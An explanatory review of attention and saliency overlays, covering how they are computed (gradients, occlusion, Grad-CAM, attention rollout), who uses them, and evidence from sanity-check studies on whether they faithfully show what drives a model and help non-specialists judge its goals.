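# Whether attention and saliency overlays help non-specialists judge and state an AI system's goals

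## What overlays are and what non-specialists are asked to do with them

An attention or saliency overlay is a coloured layer on an image, a text or a screen. It marks the parts that, by some calculation, mattered most to an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output. Researchers and companies offer overlays to help people understand systems whose inner workings are too large for anyone to read through. They often intend them for people with no training in machine learning, such as patients, drivers, judges or inspectors. They hope these users can look at the coloured parts, understand what the system is doing, and say what it should do instead.

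A *model* is the mathematical core of an AI system. It takes an *input* (a photograph, a sentence, the current picture of a game) and returns an *output* (a label, a score, a next move). Developers create a model through *training* rather than by writing out its procedure by hand. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model, often many millions of them, until its outputs on example inputs score well. An *agent* is a system whose outputs are actions that affect the inputs it receives next, such as a program that plays a video game. An agent's *reward function* is the rule that scores its behaviour during training.

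*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) describes an overlay on a traffic camera photograph. A model has labelled a road scene "congested", and a copy of the scene shows in red the regions that counted most towards that label. Most viewers will find the label sensible if the red covers a queue of cars, but will start to worry if it covers the sky. This kind of overlay is called a *saliency map*, and its brightness or colour at each point represents an importance score computed from the model. Any procedure that gives each part of the input such a score is an *attribution method*.

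An overlay on text shades words. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a company whose model flags malicious reviews, and whose software can highlight the word that weighed most in the decision for the human moderator. Other text overlays look the same to the moderator but display *attention weights*, the numbers that one type of layer inside a model uses to mix information from different parts of the input.

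When an overlay is applied to a game, its colours move during play. For example, a glow might appear around an approaching enemy in a maze just as the agent turns its figure away. A viewer will readily conclude that the agent has noticed the enemy and is fleeing, but the glow by itself is evidence only that this patch of the screen affected the choice of this move.

### Who the non-specialists are

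A non-specialist here is a person without machine-learning training, who may still be an expert in the field where the system is used. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) divide non-specialists into laypersons, such as a driver overseeing a self-driving car, and domain experts, such as doctors, judges and bankers. They point out that developers want explanations mainly to find faults in a model and improve it, while non-specialists' purposes vary even within a single task. For example, given the same predicted house price, a seller may want to know how to raise it and an estate agent may want to know why it differs from her own valuation.

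Members of the public affected by a decision may never use the system themselves. A refused loan applicant has to decide whether to contest the refusal, or what to change before applying again, which is usually called *recourse*. European data protection law entitles such people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. End users work with the system's output and have to decide on the spot whether to act on it. Their typical error is *overreliance*, which means accepting an output that is wrong.

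Clinicians and other domain experts face the same choice, but they can check the output against their own knowledge. Organisations also ask them to vet a system before anyone relies on it. Regulators, auditors and the managers who buy systems decide whether a system may run and on what conditions. They need to know how it behaves in general, so even a good explanation of one output is of limited use to them. The European Union's AI Act concerns several of these groups. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) notes that Article 13 covers the information that lets deployers, the organisations that use a system, interpret its output and use it appropriately.

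### Who has used explanations in practice

Preece and colleagues noted in 2018 that most of the literature on explaining AI came from developers, theorists and ethicists, and that users generally did not contribute. Bhatt and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the first study of how explanation methods are used in practice. They interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods, and about thirty could report on how their organisations used them. Attribution methods were by far the most popular. The people who looked at the results were mostly machine-learning engineers checking their own models, and one company that analysed video of drivers' faces had not shown its overlays to any drivers. Five of the eight deployments listed in the study served engineers, and the other three served loan officers,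 risk analysts and content moderators.

The interviewees gave reasons for this. Explanations often differed from what domain experts believed, partly because the models had picked up accidental patterns in their data, and organisations preferred to resolve such conflicts internally. Some explanations took too long to compute, and others risked leaking private data. Many organisations also had not decided what they wanted explanations for. The sample leaned towards members of the Partnership on AI, a body set up to develop good practice, so it probably did not understate how interested organisations in general were in explaining their models to the public.

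*Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reported much the same situation as in 2019. It drew on 42 interviews with practitioners, only one of whom used explanation techniques in a running product to raise users' confidence. Several said that interpreting the tools' output itself took technical knowledge.

More recent studies find that developers have a wider audience in mind. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners and researchers who explain text models. Their most common motive was to justify outputs to users and clients. All 15 used methods that score words by altering the text and observing how the output changes, and 11 called their methods insufficient for their purposes. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 users of explanation methods,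 who could name more than one intended audience. Of these, 61.8 per cent named machine-learning people, half named experts in other fields and 29.4 per cent named non-experts. Seven in ten respondents worked in universities, and 44.1 per cent reported trouble making sense of the results or explaining them to end users. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies and finds that explanation work was mostly improvised before 2022. Since 2023 it has increasingly become a regular duty, and in healthcare and finance it often involves domain experts.

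Non-specialists are most likely to encounter AI-marked images in medicine. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) examined 104 image-reading products that the United States Food and Drug Administration had cleared by October 2023. Most often, a product offered no explanation, largely because 59 per cent of the products only move urgent cases to the front of the queue. Products that did offer an explanation nearly always marked a location with a box or a heatmap. However, a box that a detection product draws around a suspected tumour is the product's answer, and it may not show what led to that answer.

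The shift since 2019 is therefore real for domain experts. The evidence is thinner for patients, applicants and other affected people, and it concerns explanations that developers meant for them more than explanations that they received and understood. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), 194 participants in a graduate course acted as developers and designed explanations for a medical device. Most produced explanations that nurses and patients could not have understood. Written policy guidance made the designs more compliant but hardly any better.

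### Four meanings of "goal"

People who hope to learn from an overlay what a system is "trying to do" may mean any of four things. An invented game helps separate them. Its designers give an agent one point for each key it picks up, and in every training maze the key happens to lie beside a red door.

| Meaning of "goal" | In the invented game | How to find it out |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective: what the scoring rule rewarded | One point for each key | Read the reward function, or ask the developers |
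| System goal: what the behaviour works towards | Perhaps keys, perhaps red doors | Watch the agent in many situations, above all where key and door are far apart |
| Cues: the features of the input that the agent relies on | A red patch on the screen | Alter the input and see what changes, or compute an overlay |
| What people want | Perhaps an opponent that is fun to play against | Ask them, or let them choose or demonstrate |

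An overlay can at most show the cues directly. Suppose the red door glows each time the agent moves towards it. The agent may be heading for the door or using it as a landmark on the way to the key. It may also be responding to the door's shape, in which case a blue door would work just as well. The glow marks a place on the screen but doesn't show which property of that place mattered or what the agent was trying to do. McNamara and colleagues make a similar distinction for medical images, where marks of location convey the "where" of a prediction and other types of explanation are needed for the "why" or the "what".

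Overlays are also hard to use for judging goals because each one covers a single output on a single input, while a goal shows up across many situations. Engineers at the company with the driver videos could learn something from the overlays for one video, but they had 100 million frames, and they learned almost nothing from averaging the coloured pixels over many videos. A viewer who wants to infer a goal from overlays has to do the generalising herself, from however many she is willing to look at.

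The model is also only one part of a deployed system. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) stress that decision rules, blacklists and guard rails surround it. A lender's model may only estimate the risk of default, while a separate rule turns that estimate into a refusal. An overlay on the model leaves out that rule, although the rule may reveal more about the lender's goals than the model does. The paper also distinguishes two questions that an applicant can easily confuse: why the system denied her credit, and why she is not creditworthy. Attribution methods address only the first question.

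### Judging a goal and stating one

To judge a system's goal, a viewer has to recognise what the system's behaviour works towards and then decide whether that goal is acceptable. Researchers can check whether the viewer recognised the goal correctly when they know what they trained the agent to do. Whether the goal is acceptable depends on what the viewer wants, which researchers cannot learn by measuring the model.

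An episode from the driver-video company shows how much the two can differ. Its engineers trained one detector for smiles and another for raised cheeks, using the same recordings with different labels. The analysis highlighted the mouth for both detectors. People who smile also raise their cheeks, so the mouth was a *spurious cue* for the cheek detector, meaning a feature that goes with the right answer in training without being a reason for it. The engineers accepted the smile detector's reliance on the mouth but considered it a fault in the cheek detector. They could not have told this difference from the coloured region alone, and recognised the fault because they already knew what each detector was for.

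Software engineers distinguish verification, which asks whether they are "building the system right", from validation, which asks whether they are "building the right system". Preece and colleagues argue that developers and theorists care more about verification, and users and ethicists more about validation. They expected saliency maps to be immediately useful to developers and theorists, but warned that other viewers might find the highlighted regions meaningless or, when the regions looked sensible, might simply see their own expectations confirmed. If they are right, saliency maps are better suited to verification by specialists than to the validation left to everyone else.

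Stating a goal means saying what the system should do, which requires more than rejecting what an overlay shows. A driver might learn from an overlay that her drowsiness alarm reacts to sunglasses. She can immediately object, but "Ignore the sunglasses" corrects a cue without specifying what the alarm should achieve. She might want it to alert her before she nods off and stay quiet when she yawns at a red light, which she could have said without the overlay.

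Another limit of overlays as an aid to stating wishes is that they can only colour what is in the input. A loan applicant may think that a lender should consider ten years of punctual rent payments. If the model never received those records, the overlay can't show them, and a person who forms her wishes by looking at it may not think to mention them. Getting people to express what they want from a system is called *elicitation*, and the question is whether people do this better with an overlay than without one.

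### From the picture to a wish fulfilled

The case for giving overlays to non-specialists depends on five steps. Each needs its own evidence, because one step can succeed while the next fails. For example, the driver may read her overlay correctly and still be misled if the colours do not match what triggers the alarm.

1. **Computing the picture.** Software turns the model's inner numbers, or its reactions to altered inputs, into scores and then into colours. What matters at this step is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what in fact drives the output.
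2. **Reading it.** The driver looks at the colours and forms a belief, for example that the alarm goes by her eyelids. *Plausibility*, the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, has its influence here, and an unfaithful picture can have plenty of it.
3. **Inferring behaviour and goals.** From that belief she works out what the alarm will do at night or with a different driver, and what it is there to prevent.
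4. **Stating a wish.** She tells the manufacturer what the alarm should do, in words, by choosing between alternatives, or by marking where it ought to look.
5. **Checking that the wish was served.** The developers change the system, and someone finds out whether the alarm now behaves as she asked. A new overlay with the colours in the right place cannot settle this, since it is again evidence about cues. Someone has to test the alarm on drowsy drivers and on wakeful ones.

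## How attention and saliency overlays are computed

A model's input x has parts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The parts of an image are usually pixels, and the parts of a text are *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that software splits the text into before a model processes it. S(x) is the output to be explained, such as the score for the label "congested" on a traffic photograph. Rᵢ is the importance score that an attribution method gives to part xᵢ. Most methods compute these scores from gradients, altered inputs, a network's inner feature maps, or attention weights.

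### Gradients

A gradient, written ∂S/∂xᵢ, measures how fast the output S would change if pixel xᵢ changed very slightly and the other pixels stayed the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built saliency maps from gradients. They started from a linear model, S = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where b is a constant and each pixel has a fixed weight wᵢ, whose size is an obvious measure of the pixel's importance. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but near any one image it behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are the gradients.

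A pixel in a colour photograph has red, green and blue values, so it has three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each and used the largest as the pixel's score. A single backward pass through the network, like those used in training, produces the whole map.

A bright pixel in such a map is one where a tiny change would move the score a lot, but that pixel may not have contributed much to the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that an important feature can *saturate* the score. For example, if a photograph shows fifty queueing cars, the "congested" score may already be as high as it can go. Slightly changing the cars' pixels then barely changes the score, so the gradient there is close to zero even though the cars are the reason for the label.

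Integrated Gradients is a method designed to deal with this. The user picks a *baseline* x̄, a neutral input such as an all-black image. Software moves in small steps from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradients on the way:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x̄ to x)

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that these scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄), so the map divides up the whole difference in S between the real image and the baseline. A related method, gradient × input, takes less computation because it computes the gradient only once, at the real input, and multiplies it by xᵢ.

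### Altering the input

Perturbation methods change part of the input, run the model again and record the difference in output. Unlike the other three families, they don't need access to the model's internal values. In an early example, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image and tracked the classifier's output. The score for each position is S(x) − S(x′), where S is the classifier's output, x is the original image and x′ is the image with a patch over that position.

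The method is slow because the model has to run once for each patch position. Ancona and colleagues cite cases that took hours for a single image. The map also depends on the patch size: when they covered the same photograph with grey squares of different sizes, only the bigger squares produced a map focused on the main subject.

Removing part of an image also means putting something else in its place. A grey square brings in colour and edges of its own, which could, for example, make a classifier more confident that it has been given a picture of an elephant. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blurred small regions instead. Let I be the current frame of a video game and (i, j) a point on it. The altered frame is

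I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole frame. M is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, highest at (i, j) and lower with distance, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is blurred near the point and unchanged far away from it. The importance of the point is half the squared change in the policy's outputs:

R(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

The *policy* is the part of the agent that selects actions. Its raw outputs, u, are numbers, one for each available action, that a later step converts into probabilities. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared changes in these numbers.

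Greydanus and colleagues computed R at every fifth pixel across and down, so each 80-by-80-pixel frame needed 256 blurred copies instead of 6,400. They enlarged the resulting map and added it to the frame in blue. Their agents also have a *critic*, an output that estimates future reward. The critic's map uses the same formula, with the single estimate in place of u, and appears in red.

The squaring discards information that a viewer might expect to see. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and its raw outputs are 2 and 0, so it favours left. Blurring an enemy changes them to 1 and 1, which removes the preference. Blurring a wall changes them to 3 and −1, which strengthens it. Blurring a cloud changes them to 3 and 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the difference between the outputs. R is ½(1 + 1) = 1 in every case, so the overlay highlights the enemy,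 the wall and the cloud equally.

The formula also blurs only the latest frame. An agent with memory, like the ones in this study, may still retain information about the ball's path from earlier frames, so the ball can stay dim in the overlay even if the policy depends on it.

### One sum, three pictures

Methods can give different results even when the model is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a model computes f = 3a + b, and the average values in the data are a = 0 and b = 5. For an input with a = 1 and b = 5, f = 8.

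| Method | Score for a | Score for b | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | a is brighter |
| Set each input to zero, record the drop | 3 | 5 | b is brighter |
| Set each input to its average, record the drop | 3 | 0 | only a is lit |

All the arithmetic is correct, but each row makes a different comparison. The gradient shows the effect of a small further change in each input. Setting inputs to zero shows each one's share of the total of 8. Setting them to their averages shows what makes this example differ from a typical one, so b, which is already at its average, scores zero.

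Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same point with a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradient is larger for the second investment (10 against 1.05), which is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. But the first investment contributes 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second only 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a "local" attribution and the contribution a "global" one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats both as natural for a linear model but swaps the two names, so the label on a map is little help to someone who doesn't know which convention it follows.

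With a zero baseline, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and setting inputs to zero all agree on any linear model, but they can disagree when inputs interact. For example, an alarm might multiply two signals, closed eyes and a lowered head, and sound only when both equal 1. Setting either signal to zero silences the alarm, so that method gives each signal the full score of 1, while Integrated Gradients gives each a half. A single number per input cannot record how inputs work together. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare can match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs unless the model behaves linearly.

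### Class activation maps

Convolutional networks, a common type of image model, process a picture with layers of small filters. Each filter in the last such layer produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. One filter might respond to pointed ears and another to wheels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way of adding these grids together, weighting each one by its effect on the class in question.

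Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map, Aᵏᵢⱼ for its value in row i and column j, Z for the number of cells in the grid, and y for the score of the class. The weight of map k is its average gradient:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The overlay is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values removed:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the class is "cat", the ear filter has weight 2 and the wheel filter has weight −1. A cell with an ear value of 3 and no wheel gets a score of 6. A cell with an ear value of 0.5 and a wheel value of 3 gets 1 − 3 = −2, which becomes zero. The overlay is then as blank there as over an empty patch of sky, although the wheel counted against "cat" and the sky had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because such regions probably belong to other classes, and because maps that kept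 them sometimes highlighted more than the intended object.

Grad-CAM separates classes well. For a photograph with a cat and a dog, it gives a different map for each animal, whereas several gradient-based methods give nearly identical maps for both. It is also fast, but its maps are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, each map starts as a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Software stretches the grid smoothly over the full photograph, which gives the red blob its soft outline. The map can show where the cat is but not why the network's label was "tiger cat" in particular. To bring out the stripes, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply it by a finer gradient map.

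### Attention weights

Attention weights come from *transformers*, the type of model behind most language systems. A transformer represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers, and its layers update this vector by mixing in information from other tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the result at position i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the vector of token j, and f(xⱼ) is a transformed version of it that the layer passes on. The attention weight αᵢⱼ is the share of token j in the mixture. To set the weights, the layer compares a "query" vector q computed from position i with a "key" vector k computed from each token j:

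αᵢⱼ = softmax(q·k / √d)

The product q·k is larger when the two vectors match more closely, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax rescales the results so that they are positive and add up to 1.

An attention overlay colours token j according to its attention weight αᵢⱼ and leaves out f(xⱼ), the value that the weight multiplies. Suppose token A has weight 0.7 and value 0.1, while token B has weight 0.3 and value 2. A is more than twice as bright, but it adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the result, while B adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, over eight times as much.

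Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT, an early transformer for text, on 992 Wikipedia extracts and found this pattern. Commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages had very large weights but short vectors, so they contributed little. Short vectors did not systematically cancel the weights of ordinary words. An attention overlay is therefore most likely to mislead about punctuation and markers, which a designer can leave uncoloured.

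The BERT model in that study has 12 layers with 12 *heads* each, a head being one separate set of attention weights. That makes 144 grids of weights for a single text, and a viewer wants one picture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way of merging them that they call *attention rollout*:

1. Average the heads in each layer to get one grid, W.
2. Replace W with A = 0.5W + 0.5I. The grid I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It stands for the *residual connection*, which carries each token's own vector past the attention step unchanged.
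3. Multiply the grids A of all the layers together, as matrices.
4. Read off the row for the position from which the model takes its answer.

A two-layer model reading a two-word text shows the effect of the multiplication. In layer 1, position 1 attends only to itself, and position 2 attends only to word 1. In layer 2, position 1, which supplies the answer, gives weight 0.8 to position 2 and 0.2 to itself. An overlay made from the last layer alone therefore shows word 2 four times as bright as word 1, even though half of the content at position 2 now comes from word 1. Rollout changes the last layer's weights to 0.6 for position 1 and 0.4 for position 2. Word 1 then gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and word 2 gets 0.2, so the rollout overlay shows word 1 four times as bright as word 2.

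Abnar and Zuidema also describe *attention flow*, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token to the answer. In a small grammar model, the results of both methods matched those of a test that blanked out words one at a time more closely than last-layer weights did.

Rollout still uses only the weights, so it has the same problem with tokens A and B. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as an approximation of how information moves through the model. Rollout also produces the same map whichever label the model chose, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) contrasts it with Grad-CAM on this point. Newer variants such as *GMAR* (2025) use gradients when merging heads.

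### From scores to colours

After the scores are computed, a developer has to decide how to draw them. Smilkov and colleagues observe that the mapping from scores to colours can greatly affect the impression a map makes. Finding out how viewers respond to such choices requires experiments with people.

To reduce the speckle in raw gradient maps, Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad, which adds different random noise to each of n copies of the image, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies changed the result little. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses about 50 copies, with noise of 5 to 20 per cent. Smoothing makes a map look more coherent whether or not the speckle is an error, which remains an open question because scattered pixels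 may really affect the output.

A score can be positive, for evidence for a label, or negative, for evidence against it. Developers may show both, drop the negative scores as Grad-CAM does, or take absolute values, which makes evidence for and against look alike. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for everyday photographs, but that the sign was useful for white digits on a black background.

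**Scale and thresholds.** A few pixels often score far higher than the rest. If the highest score sets the scale, the map can turn out almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile. Many programs also stretch each map to fill the full range of colours. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 then look the same as scores of 20 and 10, so the viewer can't tell a weak effect from a strong one. A threshold hides everything below a cut-off. Selvaraju and colleagues kept only cells above 15 per cent of the maximum when they drew boxes around objects.

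Some methods multiply each pixel's score by the pixel's value. This gives sharper maps, though some of that sharpness may come from the photograph itself. A pixel with the value zero always ends up with a score of zero. If black is stored as zero, the map won't highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

Red and blue have no fixed meaning across overlays. Ancona and colleagues use red for evidence in favour of a label and blue for evidence against it. Greydanus and colleagues use blue for the choice of action and red for the estimate of reward. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks high scores in the Grad-CAM panels, while blue marks evidence for the class in the occlusion panels next to them. Without a legend, a non-specialist cannot tell which convention applies.

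### The question behind a map

By choosing which score to explain, developers also determine which question a map can answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) sort these questions along two axes in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. One separates *pointwise* questions ("why this class?") from *contrastive* ones ("why this class rather than that one?"). The other separates questions about single classes, such as "sports car", from questions about groups, such as "car". Here f(A) is the model's score for class A, and G and H are groups of classes.

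| Question | Score to explain |
|---|---|
| Why "sports car"? | f(A) |
| Why "sports car" and not "convertible"? | f(A) − f(B) |
| Why "sports car" and not another kind of car? | f(A) − sum of f over the other cars |
| Why "car"? | sum of f over G |
| Why "car" and not "truck"? | sum of f over G − sum of f over H |

Any method that starts from a score can use a different score, such as the difference between two class scores. Suppose the wheels in a photograph add 4 to the score for "sports car" and 4 to the score for "convertible", while the solid roof adds 1 to "sports car" and takes 1 from "convertible". A pointwise map for "sports car" gives the wheels 4 and the roof 1, so the wheels are brightest. A contrastive map, which uses the difference between the two scores, gives the wheels 0 and the roof 2. Elisha and colleagues leave out the ReLU step when they adapt Grad-CAM in this way, because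 negative values now contain information about the alternative.

Nearly all common methods produce pointwise maps for a single class, and few overlays are labeled with the question they are meant to answer. A viewer who wonders why the model didn't label a car "convertible" may take the highlighted wheels as the reason. Elisha and colleagues base the axes of their taxonomy on the questions they expect users to ask, and their experiments compare maps with models rather than with questions from actual viewers. The taxonomy also covers only image classification.

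The approach extends easily to a game, where f(left) − f(right) would show what favours one move over the other. The formula of Greydanus and colleagues is less specific, showing only where a blur would change the policy's outputs at all.

### Overlays for language and vision-language models

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token has its own score. A hundred-token answer therefore has a hundred possible maps, each of which treats the earlier parts of the answer as input. Scoring words by altering the text, as the practitioners in Dhaini and colleagues' interviews did, takes a lot of computation with large models. *AtMan* (2023) estimates that LIME and SHAP, two popular methods of this type, require several hundred thousand runs of the model, and proposes altering attention inside the model instead.

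Rollout also needs adjusting for models that write text. Each position in such a model can draw only on earlier ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases the merged weights towards the start of the text.

Much recent work concerns *vision-language models*, which take both images and text as input. *DEX-AR* (2026) computes gradients with respect to each layer's attention weights and turns them into a heatmap for each generated word and one for the whole sentence. *GLIMPSE* (2025) also scores each word separately before fusing the maps, and gives more weight to words that the model produced with high confidence. In one of its examples, the map for the word "noodles" highlights a region without noodles, which a fused map could have hidden.

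Earlier words can also interfere with the map for a later one. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) uses a technique that estimates this interference, subtracts it and then filters out the remaining noise. Different methods can produce different maps of the same image. In one comparison, *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) reports that one rival method spread its colour over the whole scene and another highlighted irrelevant background. Plain attention weights are also a doubtful shortcut, since *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found no significant correlation between a head's attention to the image and its measured contribution.

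Overlays for systems that take both images and text still require choosing a baseline and deciding whether to keep the sign of the scores. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the next token, uses a black image and filler tokens as the baseline, and converts signed scores to absolute ones to compare the shares of image and text. Image and text scores are difficult to put on one scale. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), joint maps can rank the relevant part of an image too low relative to the words of the prompt. To correct this, it estimates how much the image and the text each affect the likelihood of the answer, then rescales their scores to match.

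Other vision-language models, such as CLIP, score how well an image matches a phrase, so a user can type "cat" and receive a map of where the cat is. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, explain why such a map may light up a dog when the picture contains no cat. The model represents each phrase by a vector. If the map V depends linearly on that vector, which holds for some methods and approximately for others, then

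V(cat) = cos θ × V(dog) + remainder

where θ is the angle between the vectors for "cat" and "dog". The dog's map would drop out only if cos θ were zero. Across all pairs of the 1,000 labels in ImageNet, a standard image collection, cos θ averaged 0.59 and never fell below 0.09. Bilgiç and colleagues therefore remove the part that the typed word shares with other words before they compute the map. Without that correction, and unless the remainder happens to cancel it, a faint copy of the dog stays in the map for "cat", and stretching the colours to their full range can make it as bright as a correct answer.

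## When an overlay does not show what drives the model

An overlay can itself be misleading, as when a map for "cat" shows a faint copy of a dog, and such faults add to any mistakes viewers make in reading it. Martens and colleagues give two examples from lending. An explanation may cite "employment stability" although the model does not use it, or the same method, run twice on the same applicant with different random numbers, may name different sets of important features. Most tests for such faults need no viewers. Researchers scramble the model, change its attention weights or rearrange a game, then compare maps or behaviour before and after.

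### Colour on objects that are absent

Bilgiç and colleagues measured how often maps for vision-language models highlight regions for things that are not in the picture. They used 4,276 photographs with outlined objects and nine combinations of model and overlay method. For each photograph, they computed one map for the correct label and one for a randomly chosen label that did not apply. They scored how well brightness separated the pixels of the real object, under the correct label, from all the pixels that should have been dark in either map. The average score was about 71, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best combination scored 83, and the worst, an attention-based method applied to CLIP, scored 53. In one photograph of a giraffe and a zebra, the standard methods also highlighted regions for the label "bird".

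If the ghosts come from overlap between the vectors for different words, words whose vectors overlap more should produce stronger ghosts. Bilgiç and colleagues found this pattern for all five overlay methods, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.35, so overlap explains at most about an eighth of the variation in ghost strength.

The correction, which removes the part that a word shares with other words, raised the average separation from about 71 to 76. Most of the gain came from better maps for correct labels, whose score for overlap with the real object rose from 48.2 to 51.6. The score for absent labels barely changed (40.1 to 40.3). In LLaVA-1.5, a chat model built on a CLIP image encoder, the correction raised the separation only from 73.7 to 73.9. In a study with 200 participants, people shown corrected maps were better at telling which object, if any, a map pointed to. This is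 evidence that the corrected maps match the typed word more clearly, but it does not show how the model uses the image.

An overlay for an object that isn't in the picture can still be faithful in a narrow sense. CLIP gives a picture of a dog some score for "cat", and the dog may well be what raises that score. The overlay then correctly marks where the score comes from, but most people would wrongly conclude that the model has found a cat.

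### Scrambling the model

A map that explains a model should at least depend on that model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this requirement into two tests.

The *model parameter randomisation test* replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the map for the same image. The map should change substantially, because random weights contain nothing learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers in a cascade from the output to the input, and also one layer at a time. The cascade took 17 steps for Inception v3, a standard image classifier.

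The *data randomisation test* shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a second network on them. This network can only memorise its training images. The networks in the study matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The map for such a network should differ from the map for a properly trained one. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same map as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

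| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes substantially | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes, its patches break up |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signs scramble, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the object stays marked |
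| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | (no separate finding) |

*Guided Backprop* is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, which makes its maps crisp. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied Grad-CAM's map by this finer one to bring out the stripes of the tiger cat. Both Guided Backprop and the combined method, Guided Grad-CAM, failed. Grad-CAM passed, but less clearly than the table suggests, because by one of the similarity measures its maps for Inception stayed about as similar as those of the two failing methods.

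Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. The two looked strikingly similar. An edge detector will trace the outline of a bird, and since the label is "bird", a viewer may think the outline shows why the model chose that label.

The result in the middle row of the table has a simpler cause. Gradient × input gives every black pixel a score of zero, so a white digit on a black background stays recognisable even when the gradients are random. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the correlation between the original maps and the new ones fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the model's top layers. With absolute values, which many overlays display, the maps still looked right.

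### What critics of the test replied

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a saliency method could fail a sanity check just because of the images used. In an image of a handwritten digit, a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may highlight it too because the image contains nothing else. The two maps then match even if the method is sound.

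They therefore built tasks in which the right answer differed from the eye-catching one. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop now gave clearly different maps, marking both photographs for the random network and only the espresso for the trained one. In another, they added shapes to images of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. The maps highlighted the object each network was trained to name. Guided Backprop passed these tests as well as the plain gradient did.

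Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, attacked the scoring. The tests often compare two maps A and B, from before and after randomisation, with a similarity measure called SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, σ_AB is close to zero, and so is the factor. Low similarity counts as success on this test, so a method that produces random noise does extremely well. Raw gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be partly why they pass.

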